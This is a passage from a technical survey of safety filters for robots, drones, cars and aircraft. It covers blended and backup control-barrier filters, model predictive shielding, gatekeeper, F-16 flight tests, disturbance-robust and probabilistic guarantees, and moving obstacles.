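Far inside the recoverable set, λ is close to 0, and the task policy has nearly full control. At the edge, λ is 1, and only the backup policy acts. Since the backup policy never leaves the recoverable set, the mixture doesn't either. The mixture also respects the input limits if any average of two permitted inputs is also permitted. *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022) introduced this smooth transition for drones that had to stay within a virtual fence.

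The next table compares the filters for a car that approaches a wall at 11 m/s while its task policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s². MPS and gatekeeper use half-second steps, γ is 1 per second, and β is 0.1 per metre.

| Distance to wall | MPS and gatekeeper | Backup CBF | Blended filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | +2 m/s² | +2 m/s² | +1.6 m/s² |
| 25 m | +2 m/s² | +0.9 m/s² | +0.1 m/s² |
| 14.75 m | −5 m/s² | −3.8 m/s² | −3.4 m/s² |

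The blended filter already weakens the command at 40 m, although the car needs only 12.1 m to stop. It never follows the task policy exactly, even when that would be safe, so Agrawal and colleagues preferred a switch. A larger β delays the correction but makes it steeper. Like a large γ, a larger β requires fast updates.

Blending can also make the machine oscillate. In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025) simulated an object that the task policy pushed towards a boundary at full force while the backup pushed back equally hard. The two pushes cancel where λ = ½. The backup's push is stronger closer to the boundary and the task policy's is stronger farther away, so the net force returns the object to the balance point like a spring. Near that point, the object's speed has little effect on the margin, so the motion is only weakly damped. In the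 simulation, the blended filter oscillated at the boundary and the backup CBF did not.

They fix this by calculating the smallest λ that satisfies the backup CBF's conditions. Each condition is linear in λ, so it gives a minimum share for the backup, and the filter uses the largest of these minimums. This needs no solver. For their aircraft model with eight state variables, the filter needs 24 differential equations, compared with 72 for the backup CBF. In the example with the boundary, it gave the same motion as the backup CBF. With several inputs, it may be more restrictive because it can only mix the task policy's command with the backup's. For example, if the task policy goes straight and the backup turns left, the filter can never turn right.

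### Hallway and highway

Kim and colleagues also relate the backup CBF to gatekeeper, but they prove a weaker result than for MPS. Suppose the backup CBF does not alter the task policy's action at some state or at any recoverable state close to it. The task policy then runs unaltered for a short time, during which the backup CBF guarantees that the machine stays in the recoverable set. Switching to the backup at the end of this time is therefore a valid plan, so gatekeeper would not alter the action either. The argument fails at the edge of the backup CBF's inactive set, where the task policy may not run unaltered for any length of time. If gatekeeper searches a grid of switching times, it can also miss a valid plan when the unaltered period is shorter than the grid's first step.

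In their simplest simulation, a vehicle moves past a round obstacle. The task policy follows a line on one side of the obstacle, and the backup policy heads for a line on the other side. From many positions, switching early to the backup would steer the vehicle into the obstacle, while the task policy would carry it safely past. MPS and the backup CBF reject many of these positions, and gatekeeper accepts them.

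Two further simulations measured complete tasks, with five trials each from random starting conditions.

| | Backup CBF | MPS | gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: time under the task policy | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Hallway: reached the goal | no | no | yes |
| Hallway: average computing time | 10.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 10.9 ms |
| Highway: time under the task policy | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Highway: average computing time | 27.9 ms | 2.6 ms | 3.6 ms |

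In the hallway example from the earlier discussion of changing constraints, an obstacle as wide as the corridor moves at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, and reappears on the left each time it reaches the far end. The backup policy drives the robot into the side pocket. Under MPS and the backup CBF, the robot retreated to the pocket every time the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. Under gatekeeper, which searched up to ten seconds ahead, the robot stayed in the pocket during the first pass, then left once the search found a later switch to the backup policy that was still safe. The goal area belongs to the terminal safe set, so a plan may end there instead of in the pocket.

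On the highway, the car's own lane was clear, another car occupied the next lane, and the lane beyond that was empty. The backup policy moved the car into the empty lane. MPS and the backup CBF started this lane change unnecessarily, while gatekeeper let the car drive straight on. All three methods completed the task.

The time gatekeeper's longer search takes depends on how often the first attempt succeeds. On the highway, the longest switching time, six seconds, was always valid, so the search usually ended at once. In the hallway, gatekeeper had to try many shorter switching times. Running the simulations in parallel cut its average search time there from 10.9 ms to 1.3 ms, the same as for MPS.

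The results support the criticism of early switching, but each scenario had only five trials, and all the highway trials used the same arrangement of obstacles. Dimitra Panagou, one of the paper's authors, also helped develop gatekeeper. The choice of backup policy also favoured a filter that could wait. On a clear lane, a backup that braked without changing lanes would probably have let MPS drive straight on as well. The size of the gap between gatekeeper and MPS is therefore specific to these scenarios, although the proof that gatekeeper accepts every state MPS accepts is general.

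### Flight tests on an F-16

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 tests, over five flights, of a blended filter called Guardrails on a full-size jet. The filter flew in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing flight software, in a collaboration with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. A human pilot replaced the task policy and deliberately tried to break the limits.

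The filter had to keep the aircraft above an altitude floor, below a ceiling and on the permitted side of a geofence. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter, which took the aircraft away from the fence without bringing it closer to either altitude limit. The terminal safe set consisted of the states in which the aircraft had completed the turn.

Guardrails used the exponential mixing rule above, with h as the smallest constraint margin along the simulated turn. Singletary and colleagues chose blending because the gradients that a backup CBF needs are computationally demanding for an aircraft model. Their model had eight state variables and treated the jet as a point mass in still air. The same rule had earlier stopped a quadrotor flying at over 100 km/h before it crossed a virtual wall.

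A separate limit kept the load factor, the number of g's the pilot feels, between 0.2 and 4. The filter enforced it by clipping the command to that range. The limit also restricts how steeply the aircraft can bank in a level turn. A bank of φ degrees requires 1/cos φ g's, so a 75-degree bank, which the jet reached in one test, requires 3.9.

In the altitude test, the pilot first tried to climb through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then to dive through a floor at 18,700 feet. The aircraft crossed neither, and the pilot kept some control throughout because λ never reached 1. When the pilot turned away from a limit, λ fell quickly.

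In the geofence test, the aircraft flew straight at the boundary, and Guardrails banked it until it flew parallel to the fence. The pilot then tried to roll towards the fence for about 25 seconds, but λ was close to 1 and the aircraft held its course. Later tests combined the fence with the altitude and load limits. In one, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits for ten minutes. The aircraft stayed within the fence and altitude limits in all of these tests.

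The load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. In the model, the aircraft approaches a commanded load smoothly and without overshooting, but the real controls behave in a more complicated way. Singletary and colleagues still count all 14 tests as successes. They suggest leaving a margin below the limit or using a better model of the controls. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests, which the filter could not prevent because neither its model nor its constraints included airspeed.

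The flights also reproduced the weaknesses of blending. While the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, λ fluctuated and the aircraft bobbed gently up and down. Giving the backup more authority near the limit would have reduced the motion, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control there. Guardrails also began to intervene well above the altitude floor. A better backup manoeuvre alone could delay the intervention. Retuning β could too, but the filter would then have to take control from the pilot more abruptly.

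## Allowing for disturbances and model error

The F-16 exceeded its load limits because its controls behaved differently from the shield's model. Gusts, worn brakes and learned models cause similar errors, and the proofs so far do not cover them. A shield can plan for the worst possible error or allow a small probability of failure. Some shields can also return the machine to safety after a violation.

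### How a push breaks the next check

Adding a disturbance w to the earlier example gives x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, where w can take any value between −0.1 and 0.1. The motor limit is still 0.5 and the constraint is still |x| ≤ 3. The terminal safe set is |x| ≤ 0.714, with u = −0.7x inside it. Outside it, the backup policy pushes at full strength towards zero.

Suppose an MPS shield with a horizon of ten steps ignores w. The system is at x = 2.2, and the task policy proposes u = −0.44, which would hold it there. In the simulation, ten full pushes bring the system from 2.2 to 0.64, so the shield accepts the action. A disturbance of 0.1 then moves the real system to 2.3. From there, ten full pushes would bring it only to 1.26, and the next check fails whatever the task policy proposes.

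MPS still applies the backup policy, which succeeds after 13 steps if the disturbances stop. If they continue at 0.1, the state climbs from 2.3 to 2.36, 2.43 and 2.52, and passes 3 on the seventh step. A PSF with the same horizon finds no plan at 2.3, so it has no input to apply.

### Planning for the worst push

With a full push against the worst disturbance, the next state is 1.2x − 0.4, which is smaller than x only if x is below 2. The largest *robust* invariant set, in which some controller can keep the system despite any allowed disturbance, therefore ends at 2.0. By the same reasoning, the backup policy can recover in N steps from every state with |x| ≤ 2 − (2 − 0.714)/1.2^N.

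| Largest \|x\| | No disturbance | Disturbances up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest invariant set | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Recoverable in 10 steps | 2.21 | 1.79 |
| Recoverable in 5 steps | 1.78 | 1.48 |

A shield that uses the right-hand column keeps the system safe forever, provided that the disturbance never exceeds 0.1. The task policy loses a fifth of its range, which no sound shield could avoid. Overestimating the disturbance shrinks the range further, and unnecessarily. If the true limit were 0.05, the largest robust set would extend to 2.25, but a shield designed for 0.1 would still use the smaller set.

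The terminal safe set must also remain invariant under disturbances. A single resting point no longer qualifies, because any nonzero disturbance moves the system off it. Under u = −0.7x the system follows x⁺ = 0.5x + w, so an interval |x| ≤ s is invariant only if 0.5s + 0.1 ≤ s, which means s must be at least 0.2. The interval |x| ≤ 0.714 meets this condition.

### Tightening the constraints along the plan

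A PSF can keep planning with the undisturbed model if it leaves room for the real state to stray from the plan. How much room it needs depends on whether the controller corrects deviations as they arise. In the example, a fixed list of inputs lets every deviation grow by 20% per step. If the controller adds a correction of −0.7 times the deviation, the deviation halves at each step.

| Steps ahead | Largest deviation, fixed inputs | Largest deviation, with corrections | Motor input left for the plan |
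|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.395 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 2.60 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

*Constraint tightening* subtracts these deviations from the limits. Ten steps ahead, the planned state must stay within 2.8 instead of 3, and the planned input within 0.36 instead of 0.5, because the corrections may use the rest of the motor's strength. The filter shrinks the terminal safe set in the same way. With a five-step plan, it then allows starting states up to 1.48, which exactly matches the worst-case result above. In systems with several state variables, tightening can be more conservative than an exact worst-case calculation.

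The growing allowance makes the next problem solvable. Suppose a disturbance pushes the system 0.1 away from its plan. The filter can shift the old plan forward by one step and add the corrections. The state that was two steps ahead is now one step ahead, so its allowance falls from 0.15 to 0.10. This frees 0.05, which equals the deviation that remains at that state after one correction.

The nonlinear filter that Wabersich and Zeilinger introduced in 2018 uses the same idea with a learned model. It multiplies each limit i steps ahead by 1 − εᵢ, where

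εᵢ = ε(1 − √ρ^i)/(1 − √ρ).

Here ε sets the size of the allowance, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly a controller can remove deviations. This controller must exist, but the filter never computes it, because replanning from the measured state corrects the deviations.

When the filter cannot find a full-length plan, it shortens the horizon, as it does with an exact model. The tightening ensures that a shorter plan still exists if the model error stays small enough. With a horizon of 20, three failures in a row shorten the horizon to 17 steps. If the failures continue until no steps are left, the system is in the terminal safe set and the terminal controller takes over. The filter tries the full horizon first at every step, so it returns to the full horizon as soon as it finds a full-length plan. While the plan shrinks, the task policy has less and less freedom, because the system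 must reach the terminal safe set by a fixed deadline.

Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter guarantees that, with probability at least p, chosen by the designer, the system never breaks a constraint during the whole run. The risk does not grow with time because they assume a deterministic system with fixed but unknown parameters. If the estimated range of parameters contains the true ones, it contains them at every step. The filter also restricts its plans to states and inputs where the model is accurate enough, which lets the system explore outwards as data accumulate.

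The theorem guarantees that for every allowance ε some sufficiently small model error is tolerable, but it does not give a bound on that error. In the pendulum experiment, Wabersich and Zeilinger chose ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02 by repeated simulation. These values tighten the limits by 2% one step ahead and by 36% at step 19. They measured model error by one standard deviation, which a Gaussian error exceeds about a third of the time. The absence of violations is encouraging, but the experiment therefore does not test a high-probability guarantee.

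### Why a bound per step is not enough

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so there is no worst case to plan for and a shield can only limit the probability of failure. A limit on that probability at each step is weaker than the same limit over the whole run, because the risk accumulates across steps.

If each step fails independently with probability 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. At 20 decisions per second, 1,000 steps take 50 seconds. If failures may depend on one another, the risk is bounded only by the sum of the per-step probabilities, which is 100% here, as it was for the camera-based filters. To keep the total risk below 1% for an hour at that rate, the shield would need to limit the probability of failure to about one in seven million per decision.

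A constant limit above zero can't give a guarantee for all time, because the sum of the limits grows with every step. The limits can instead shrink from step to step so that their sum stays finite, but then each check must be stricter than the last.

### Tubes around a nominal plan

*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) assumes a known model plus random disturbances from a known distribution. Its backup policy first plans a path to a resting state without disturbances, then uses a second predictive controller to follow that path. The shield simulates the backup policy following the path many times with random disturbances and fits a box around the deviations at each step. The boxes form a *tube* around the planned path. The shield accepts an action only if the whole tube satisfies the constraints and ends in the terminal safe set.

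The number of simulated runs determines how far the designer can trust the boxes. For n state variables, a box that contains all m samples misses at most a fraction ε of future deviations, with confidence 1 − δ, if

m ≥ (n ln(2em/n) + ln(4/δ))/ε².

The experiments used 1,500 samples and four state variables. At 95% confidence, the formula gives an ε of about 15% for each box. The proof adds these errors along the path, so with seven boxes the total exceeds 100%. The actual tubes may have been much more reliable, but the theorem does not prove that they were.

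Even with enough samples, the theorem guarantees only one step at a time that if the current state is robustly recoverable, the next one is too, with high probability. The paper acknowledges that this does not ensure safety over an infinite run, but argues that nothing stronger is possible because a large disturbance could occur at any step. That is true of unbounded noise, but the noise in the experiments never exceeded 0.01, so a worst-case guarantee might have been possible.

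Robust MPS had no violations in three simulated tasks, each with 50 scenarios and three random seeds. If the 150 runs per task were independent, this result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2% on each task. MPS without an allowance for noise was only slightly safer than the unshielded policy. On the hardest task, in which a particle that could not move sideways had to avoid obstacles, robust MPS reached the goal about 20% less often than the unshielded policy.

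The implementation also took two shortcuts that break the guarantee. It computed the boxes once, from a single starting state, and reused them everywhere, and it estimated the terminal safe set from sampled runs without proving that the set was invariant.

### Checking by repeated simulation

A designer who only wants to know how often the backup policy succeeds does not need the boxes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, Li and Xu, 2021) describes a shield that simulates the proposed action and the backup policy K times with random disturbances, and accepts the action only if all K runs succeed.

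If the true failure probability were ε or more, all K runs would succeed with probability at most (1 − ε)^K. Requiring this to be no greater than δ gives

K ≥ ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For ε = δ = 5%, the shield needs 59 runs. The number of samples grows roughly as 1/ε, compared with n/ε² for the boxes. Bastani and colleagues estimated the time per decision for both methods on the cart-pole.

| ε and δ | Robust MPS | Statistical MPS |
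|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.88 s | 0.15 s |
| 5% | 56.92 s | 0.39 s |
| 1% | 1,958 s | 3.03 s |

The method assumes bounded disturbances that the designer can sample, and dynamics that change smoothly. The terminal safe set is a union of balls around resting states. Each ball must be large enough for the regulator's pull towards the centre to outweigh the disturbance and the error of the linear model. The same condition gave 0.2 in the example. The backup policy chooses only among resting states whose ball contains the current state. This restriction fixes the gap in Bastani's 2019 proof, where the nearest resting state could be the wrong one to choose.

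Statistical MPS has a guarantee for the whole run only if the tolerances shrink at each step. At step t, counting from zero, the shield must replace ε with 6ε/((t + 1)²π²), which sums to ε over all steps, and shrink δ in the same way. Every accepted action relies on one backup run, so adding up the probabilities that these runs fail bounds the risk for all time. With ε = δ = 5% in total, the number of simulated runs per decision grows as follows.

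| Decision | Permitted failure probability | Simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3% | 114 |
| 10th | 0.03% | about 26,600 |
| 100th | 0.0003% | about 4.2 million |
| 1,000th | 0.000003% | about 570 million |

At the speed measured for 59 runs, the hundredth decision would take more than seven hours. A designer who knows that the task lasts 1,000 steps can instead divide the tolerance equally among the steps, but each decision would still need about 198,000 runs, which would take 22 minutes.

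Bastani and colleagues expect practical systems to keep ε and δ constant, as their own experiments did. They used 59 runs per decision, which corresponds to values of 5% (the paper prints 0.95). At that setting the bound gives no guarantee for runs longer than 20 steps. Yet the shielded cart-pole stayed safe in all 100 test runs of 1,000 steps with added noise. The real risk was evidently far below the bound, though only the tests show this. The noise was Gaussian, which violates the assumption of bounded disturbances.

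### Learning the error with a Gaussian process

Both sampling methods require a model of the disturbances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the dynamics from data instead. A *Gaussian process* predicts the next state together with a standard deviation, which is larger where data are scarce. The shield uses formulas rather than sampling to propagate this uncertainty through the proposed action and the backup run. It accepts the action if an ellipsoid around each predicted state satisfies the constraints and the last ellipsoid lies inside the invariant set. A stricter safety level requires larger ellipsoids but no extra computation.

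The method still needs a linear backup policy and an invariant set in which that policy withstands every permitted disturbance. Constructing them requires knowing the dynamics reasonably well near the resting state, even though the method treats the dynamics as unknown. The proof also assumes that the learned error bars are correct with probability 1 − δ and that the predicted distributions are nearly Gaussian.

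The guarantee comes from summing the tolerances over all steps. It covers a run of fixed length if the tolerance is constant, or an infinite run if the tolerances shrink. The results table gives a tolerance of 0.001% per step and lower bounds of 98% for the cart-pole and 90% for a longer task, but these bounds match a tolerance of 0.01% over 200 and 1,000 steps, respectively.

The size of the ellipsoids is a more serious problem. The algorithm takes their radius from the normal distribution of a single variable, which gives 3.72 standard deviations for 0.01%. With four variables, as in the cart-pole, an ellipsoid of this radius leaves out about 0.8% of the probability. It would need a radius of 4.85 to leave out only 0.01%, and a still larger one to cover every step of the backup run at once. The check is less optimistic for a single flat constraint, which the state crosses with probability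 at most 0.01%. But a box in four dimensions has eight faces, and the risks add up across faces as well as steps. Supporting the listed bounds therefore requires larger ellipsoids, which would make the shield more conservative.

In ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each, the shielded policy had no violations at the end of training. Among the methods with perfect safety, it earned the highest or joint-highest reward in seven tasks. Violations occurred early in training, before the model's error bars were reliable. This is a serious limitation for a method meant to protect a machine while it learns, because the guarantee holds only after the machine has collected enough data.

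The shield was most restrictive on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 observed variables. The shield intervened at every step, and the robot earned only the reward for staying upright. The verified invariant set and the linear backup policy were too limited to let the robot hop.

### Recovering after a violation

Any error bound can be wrong. An unexpectedly strong gust may leave a PSF with no valid plan, or push the machine across a constraint. For such cases, Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed a *predictive barrier function* in 2021, which measures the smallest total constraint violation possible for any plan from the current state.

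The filter solves two problems at each step. The first finds the smallest possible constraint violation. The second finds the input closest to the task policy's proposal among plans that violate each constraint by no more than the first solution does. Both problems always have a solution. When a plan without violations exists, the filter works as an ordinary PSF with tightened constraints.

Permitting violations does not ensure that they end. Suppose the best plan exceeds a limit by 0.2 three steps from now. One step later, that violation is two steps away but still 0.2, so the total violation has not changed. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits more at later steps, for example by 0.01 per step. As the predicted violation comes one step closer, the limit there becomes 0.01 looser, and the total falls to 0.19. If the plan does not reach the terminal safe set, a barrier function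 for its last state ensures similar progress.

The theorem guarantees that the system converges to the states from which a plan without constraint violations exists. It assumes that the model is exact from then on and that the system starts within a certain region around those states. It does not limit how long the recovery takes or how far the system exceeds the constraints in the meantime. Wabersich and Zeilinger demonstrated the method in simulation on a linear system with two state variables and on a nonlinear vehicle.

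A solution to the softened problem is not evidence that the machine can recover. In the example, the motor cannot bring the system back from x = 2.6, even without disturbances. The filter would still find the plan with the smallest violation and return an input, while the state continued to move away.

### What happens between samples

A shield that checks only sampled states can miss an obstacle between them, as in the earlier pedestrian example. The designer can enlarge every obstacle by half the distance travelled between checks, or 0.3 m for a vehicle moving at 12 m/s with 20 checks a second. Simulating the path at finer intervals instead takes more computation but leaves the task policy more room.

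The simulation must also update the backup policy's action as often as the real controller does. Suppose the simulation recalculates the steering every 10 ms while the real controller holds each command for 50 ms. The real vehicle then turns later than the simulated one, and a recovery that barely succeeds in the simulation may fail on the road. Yun and colleagues state their guarantee for a controller that holds its commands between updates. They extend it to the path between samples only if the updates are fast enough and the dynamics are smooth enough.

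Discrete-time control is one possible reason the MPS baseline in their lane-keeping comparison kept only 97.8% of episodes safe. But movement between samples cannot by itself explain violations of up to 0.67 m. Even at 12 m/s, the limits on acceleration and turning keep the vehicle's sideways acceleration below about 13 m/s², so a vehicle that is inside the lane at two samples 50 ms apart can stray at most 4 mm outside it between them.

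Another possible cause, besides the unrecoverable starting states suggested earlier, is that the simulated backup differed from the one that drove the vehicle. The same baseline kept the simulated quadrotor safe in all 10,000 test flights, so running MPS in discrete time does not inherently cause the problem. An engineer could distinguish the two explanations by recording whether the backup run succeeds from each starting state and comparing later backup runs with their simulations.

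### Checks on a claimed guarantee

The following checks apply to any shield claimed to withstand disturbances. The symptoms can have more than one cause, but they show where to look first.

| Check | Symptom if it fails |
|---|---|
| Can the backup recover from the starting state under the assumed disturbances? | Violations come soon after the start, even if the shield refuses every proposed action. |
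| Do measured prediction errors stay within the assumed bound? | The next check fails, or the PSF finds no plan, directly after an accepted action. |
| Is the terminal safe set invariant under disturbances? | The machine enters the set under the backup policy and then drifts out. |
| Do the motors have enough strength left for corrections? | Commands stay at their limits during recovery while the deviation from the plan grows. |
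| Does the probability bound cover the whole run? | Short tests are safe, but the share of runs with a violation rises with their length. |
| Do the sampled disturbances match the real ones, and do stored tubes fit the current state? | Backup runs fail more often than the stated tolerance, especially far from the states used to build the tubes. |
| Are a learned model's error bars reliable before the shield depends on them? | Violations cluster early in training or in states with little data. |
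| Does the simulated backup use the same timing and commands as the real one? | Simulated and real backup runs diverge even without disturbances, and more so at lower update rates. |
| Does the check cover the path between samples? | The controller's log shows no violation, but a faster sensor records one. |
| Is there a safe input when the solver fails? | The machine repeats its last command, or receives none, after the solver reports a failure. |

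## Moving obstacles and several agents

When obstacles move, the constraint set changes over time, so a resting state belongs in the terminal safe set only if nothing else can reach it. A car parked short of a fixed wall remains safe, but a helicopter hovering 100 m from a wildfire is unsafe because a fire front advancing at 8 km/h reaches it in 45 seconds.

When the surroundings change, the constraint set and the terminal safe set both depend on time. Once the machine enters the terminal safe set, the backup policy must keep it there as the set moves, and the set must always lie inside the current constraint set. The shield can check this only by making assumptions about how obstacles and other agents will move. The designer has four main options.

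| Option | Assumption about others | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| A refuge | They cannot enter it | No collision |
| Worst-case prediction | They keep to known physical limits, and often to traffic rules | No collision while they do |
| Rest before contact | They keep to a known top speed | The machine is never moving when something touches it |
| An agreed manoeuvre | Every agent carries out its part | No collision among the agents or with known fixed obstacles |

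### Two cars in one lane

The car from the first section can accelerate at 2 m/s², brakes at 5 m/s² and chooses an action every half second. Suppose it is following another car and both are driving at 20 m/s. The follower's backup policy is to brake fully. Its shield must allow for the leader starting to brake just as the follower begins its proposed action.

The gap must be at least the distance the follower covers before it stops, minus the distance the leader covers. Full braking from 20 m/s takes 40 m. If the follower first holds its speed for half a second, it covers 50 m in all. A leader that brakes equally hard covers 40 m, so the follower needs a gap of 10 m. A leader that stops almost instantly, such as one that hits a stationary lorry, covers almost no distance, so the follower needs a gap of 50 m.

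| Follower's next half second | Gap if the leader brakes at 5 m/s² | Gap if the leader stops dead |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 0 m | 40 m |
| Steady speed | 10 m | 50 m |
| Accelerating at 2 m/s² | 14.35 m | 54.35 m |

At this speed, allowing for the leader to stop dead adds 40 m to every gap, far more than the follower's choice of action does. But the smaller gap is safe only if the assumption about the leader's braking is right. If the leader can brake at 8 m/s², a follower 10 m behind at steady speed hits it at a relative speed of 8.4 m/s.

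The backup plan ends with both cars at rest, which is safe only if the leader doesn't reverse. Agrawal and colleagues also assume this in an adaptive cruise control example. The plan also fails if a third car, driving at 15 m/s, pulls in 15 m ahead and then brakes fully, because the follower needs a gap of 17.5 m even if it brakes at once. The shield must either predict such a manoeuvre or rely on a traffic rule that forbids it.

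### Predicting where others could be

A worst-case prediction replaces each moving object with the set of all places it could occupy at each future moment. A person who can move at up to 2 m/s could be anywhere within 2 m of where they started after one second, and within 10 m after five. The backup plan must avoid the whole set for each moment.

The circle a person could reach grows with time, so a slower backup manoeuvre has to avoid a larger area. From 14 m/s, a car stops in 3.5 seconds if it brakes at 4 m/s² and in 7 seconds at 2 m/s². The circle has four times the area at the end of the gentler stop as at the end of the harder one. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) argues that very comfortable emergency plans make a car too cautious for this reason, and uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

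The circle also never stops growing. A person 30 m from a stopped car could reach it in 15 seconds, so a check with no time limit would reject every stopping place on an open street. Assuming that drivers follow traffic rules can remove this difficulty. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) computes where other cars could be under their strongest acceleration and braking, but assumes that no driver hits the car directly in front. The prediction can then leave out the stretch of lane just behind the automated car, which makes stopping in the lane an acceptable end to a plan, but the guarantee no longer covers being hit from behind by a driver who isn't looking.

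The prediction must also include traffic that the car cannot see. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes three collisions in 2023 and 2024 between driverless Waymo cars and road users hidden behind a bus, a delivery truck and an SUV. The paper's planner tracks every position and speed that a hidden, rule-abiding vehicle could have. If the car watches the mouth of a side street and no vehicle emerges, it can rule out every vehicle that would have had to emerge by then.

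The planner accounts for both the worst case and a likely future in which visible traffic behaves as predicted and nobody else appears. It can therefore slow down a little before a blind corner instead of driving on until a shield forces it to brake hard. If it finds no new safe plan, it keeps the previous fallback. Nyberg and colleagues tested this in simulation, adjusting only the car's speed and assuming that its sensors detect everything in their line of sight.

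### Refuges that stand still or move

A refuge, such as the side pocket in the earlier hallway test, allows the strongest guarantee because the machine only has to avoid others on the way there. However, the task policy can go only to places from which the backup policy can still reach the refuge before an obstacle arrives.

A refuge near a spreading fire has to move. In an example by Agrawal and colleagues, a helicopter flies near a fire that spreads outwards at no more than 2 m/s. An imaginary point starts 1 m ahead of the fire front and moves directly away from it at 2 m/s. The terminal safe set contains the states in which the helicopter's combined position and velocity error relative to this point is at most 1. The fire can never overtake this set, and a regulator keeps the helicopter in it.

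Contrary to the example, a linear quadratic regulator makes this ball of states invariant only if its gain on position is exactly 1. With any other gain, the state can leave the ball briefly before it converges. The designer can instead use one of the regulator's level sets, as long as it fits inside the ball.

### Surroundings discovered on the way

A robot in an unmapped building has a similar problem even if nothing moves, because its constraint set depends on what it has seen. Gatekeeper, the method described earlier that searches for a switching time, handles both cases. It confines each plan to space the robot's sensors have shown to be free, and keeps the last valid plan if it finds no new one. Agrawal and colleagues presented it at a robotics conference in 2023 and published a fuller journal version in 2024.

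The old plan stays valid under two conditions. First, any place the robot predicts to be free at a given moment must be free then. Second, new measurements may add to the space predicted free for that moment but never remove any. Both conditions hold for the fire if the robot always assumes the fastest possible spread, because each new image will then show that the fire has advanced no farther than predicted. A gate that drops without warning, as in the earlier example, violates the first condition.

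The main simulation was a 50-minute helicopter flight along the edge of a growing fire. The task policy was meant to keep the helicopter 100 m from the fire at 15 m/s, and the backup policy flew it directly away from the fire. The helicopter received an image of the fire only every ten seconds. Its only other information about the fire was that it could not spread faster than 8 km/h.

| Method | Closest distance to fire | Mean distance | Mean speed |
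|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 32 m inside it | 98 m | 15.1 m/s |
| FASTER | 40 m | 101 m | 12.6 m/s |
| Blended filter | 81 m | 240 m | 10.1 m/s |
| gatekeeper | 49 m | 108 m | 14.9 m/s |

FASTER, an existing trajectory planner, kept its plans in free space but looked only a limited time ahead, so the helicopter flew into a pocket in the fire front and was surrounded. Gatekeeper kept the helicopter out of the pocket because it found no plan that led safely out again. The blended filter's constant share of the backup command kept the helicopter too far from the fire. Agrawal and colleagues had to adapt FASTER and the blended filter to a moving fire, so the comparison may not show them at their best.

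Excess caution about the fire reduced the task policy's performance, but less than proportionally. Doubling the top spread rate used in gatekeeper from 8 to 16 km/h raised the mean distance by 37% and lowered the mean speed by 19%.

In a second set of simulations, a quadrotor had to cross 15 unmapped corridors full of pillars. The backup policy stopped the quadrotor inside space it had already seen. Gatekeeper reached the goal in 13 corridors, and a filter that optimised a whole trajectory reached it in 10. Neither collided. Gatekeeper needed roughly a tenth of the other filter's computing time. It was slower on average in the five easiest corridors (0.61 m/s against 0.86 m/s) but faster in the five hardest (0.71 m/s against 0.51 m/s).

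On a real quadrotor with all computing on board, the path planner treated unseen space as free, while gatekeeper treated it as occupied. The planner first aimed for a gap 0.45 m wide. Gatekeeper required 0.58 m to allow for the drone, the map's resolution and two safety margins, so the drone stopped and turned to look around. The software added an imaginary obstacle on that route to prevent the planner from proposing it again. This happened nine times before the drone reached its goal.

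The obstacles in the quadrotor tests did not move. If they could, one might emerge from any unseen space, so the predicted free space would shrink from all sides. The drone planned within a block of free space at most 2 m high. If unseen obstacles could move at 1 m/s in any direction, that block would vanish within one second, but the simulated backup manoeuvre took two seconds. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest recognising which objects can move.

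### Promising only to stop before contact

Designers who cannot rule out that someone will walk into a stationary robot can still offer a weaker guarantee called *passive safety*, which requires the robot to be at rest before any contact. In effect, this changes the constraint from "no contact" to "no contact while moving". A stopped robot satisfies the new constraint for as long as it stays at rest, whatever others do, so the set of resting states is again a valid terminal safe set.

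In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved passive safety with a theorem prover, assuming only a known top speed for the obstacles. For example, a robot at 2 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² takes one second and 1 m to stop. A person approaching at up to 2 m/s can cover 2 m in that time, so the robot must start braking by the time they are 3 m apart.

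A passively safe robot may still stop directly in front of someone who can no longer avoid it. *Passive friendly safety* also leaves the other party room to stop, which requires assuming a maximum reaction time and a minimum braking strength for them. Suppose the person takes one second to react after the robot has stopped, then slows at 2 m/s². They need another 3 m to stop, so the robot must start braking at 6 m instead of 3 m. Mitsch and colleagues also define a version for robots that cannot see behind them, in which the robot is responsible only for collisions to the front and sides.

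Later systems have used similar guarantees. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) requires a robot to be able to stop before any potential collision, in case pedestrians don't behave as predicted. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) builds an emergency manoeuvre into every trajectory a robot can choose and guarantees that the robot responds correctly to its predictions, but this guarantee doesn't apply if a prediction is wrong.

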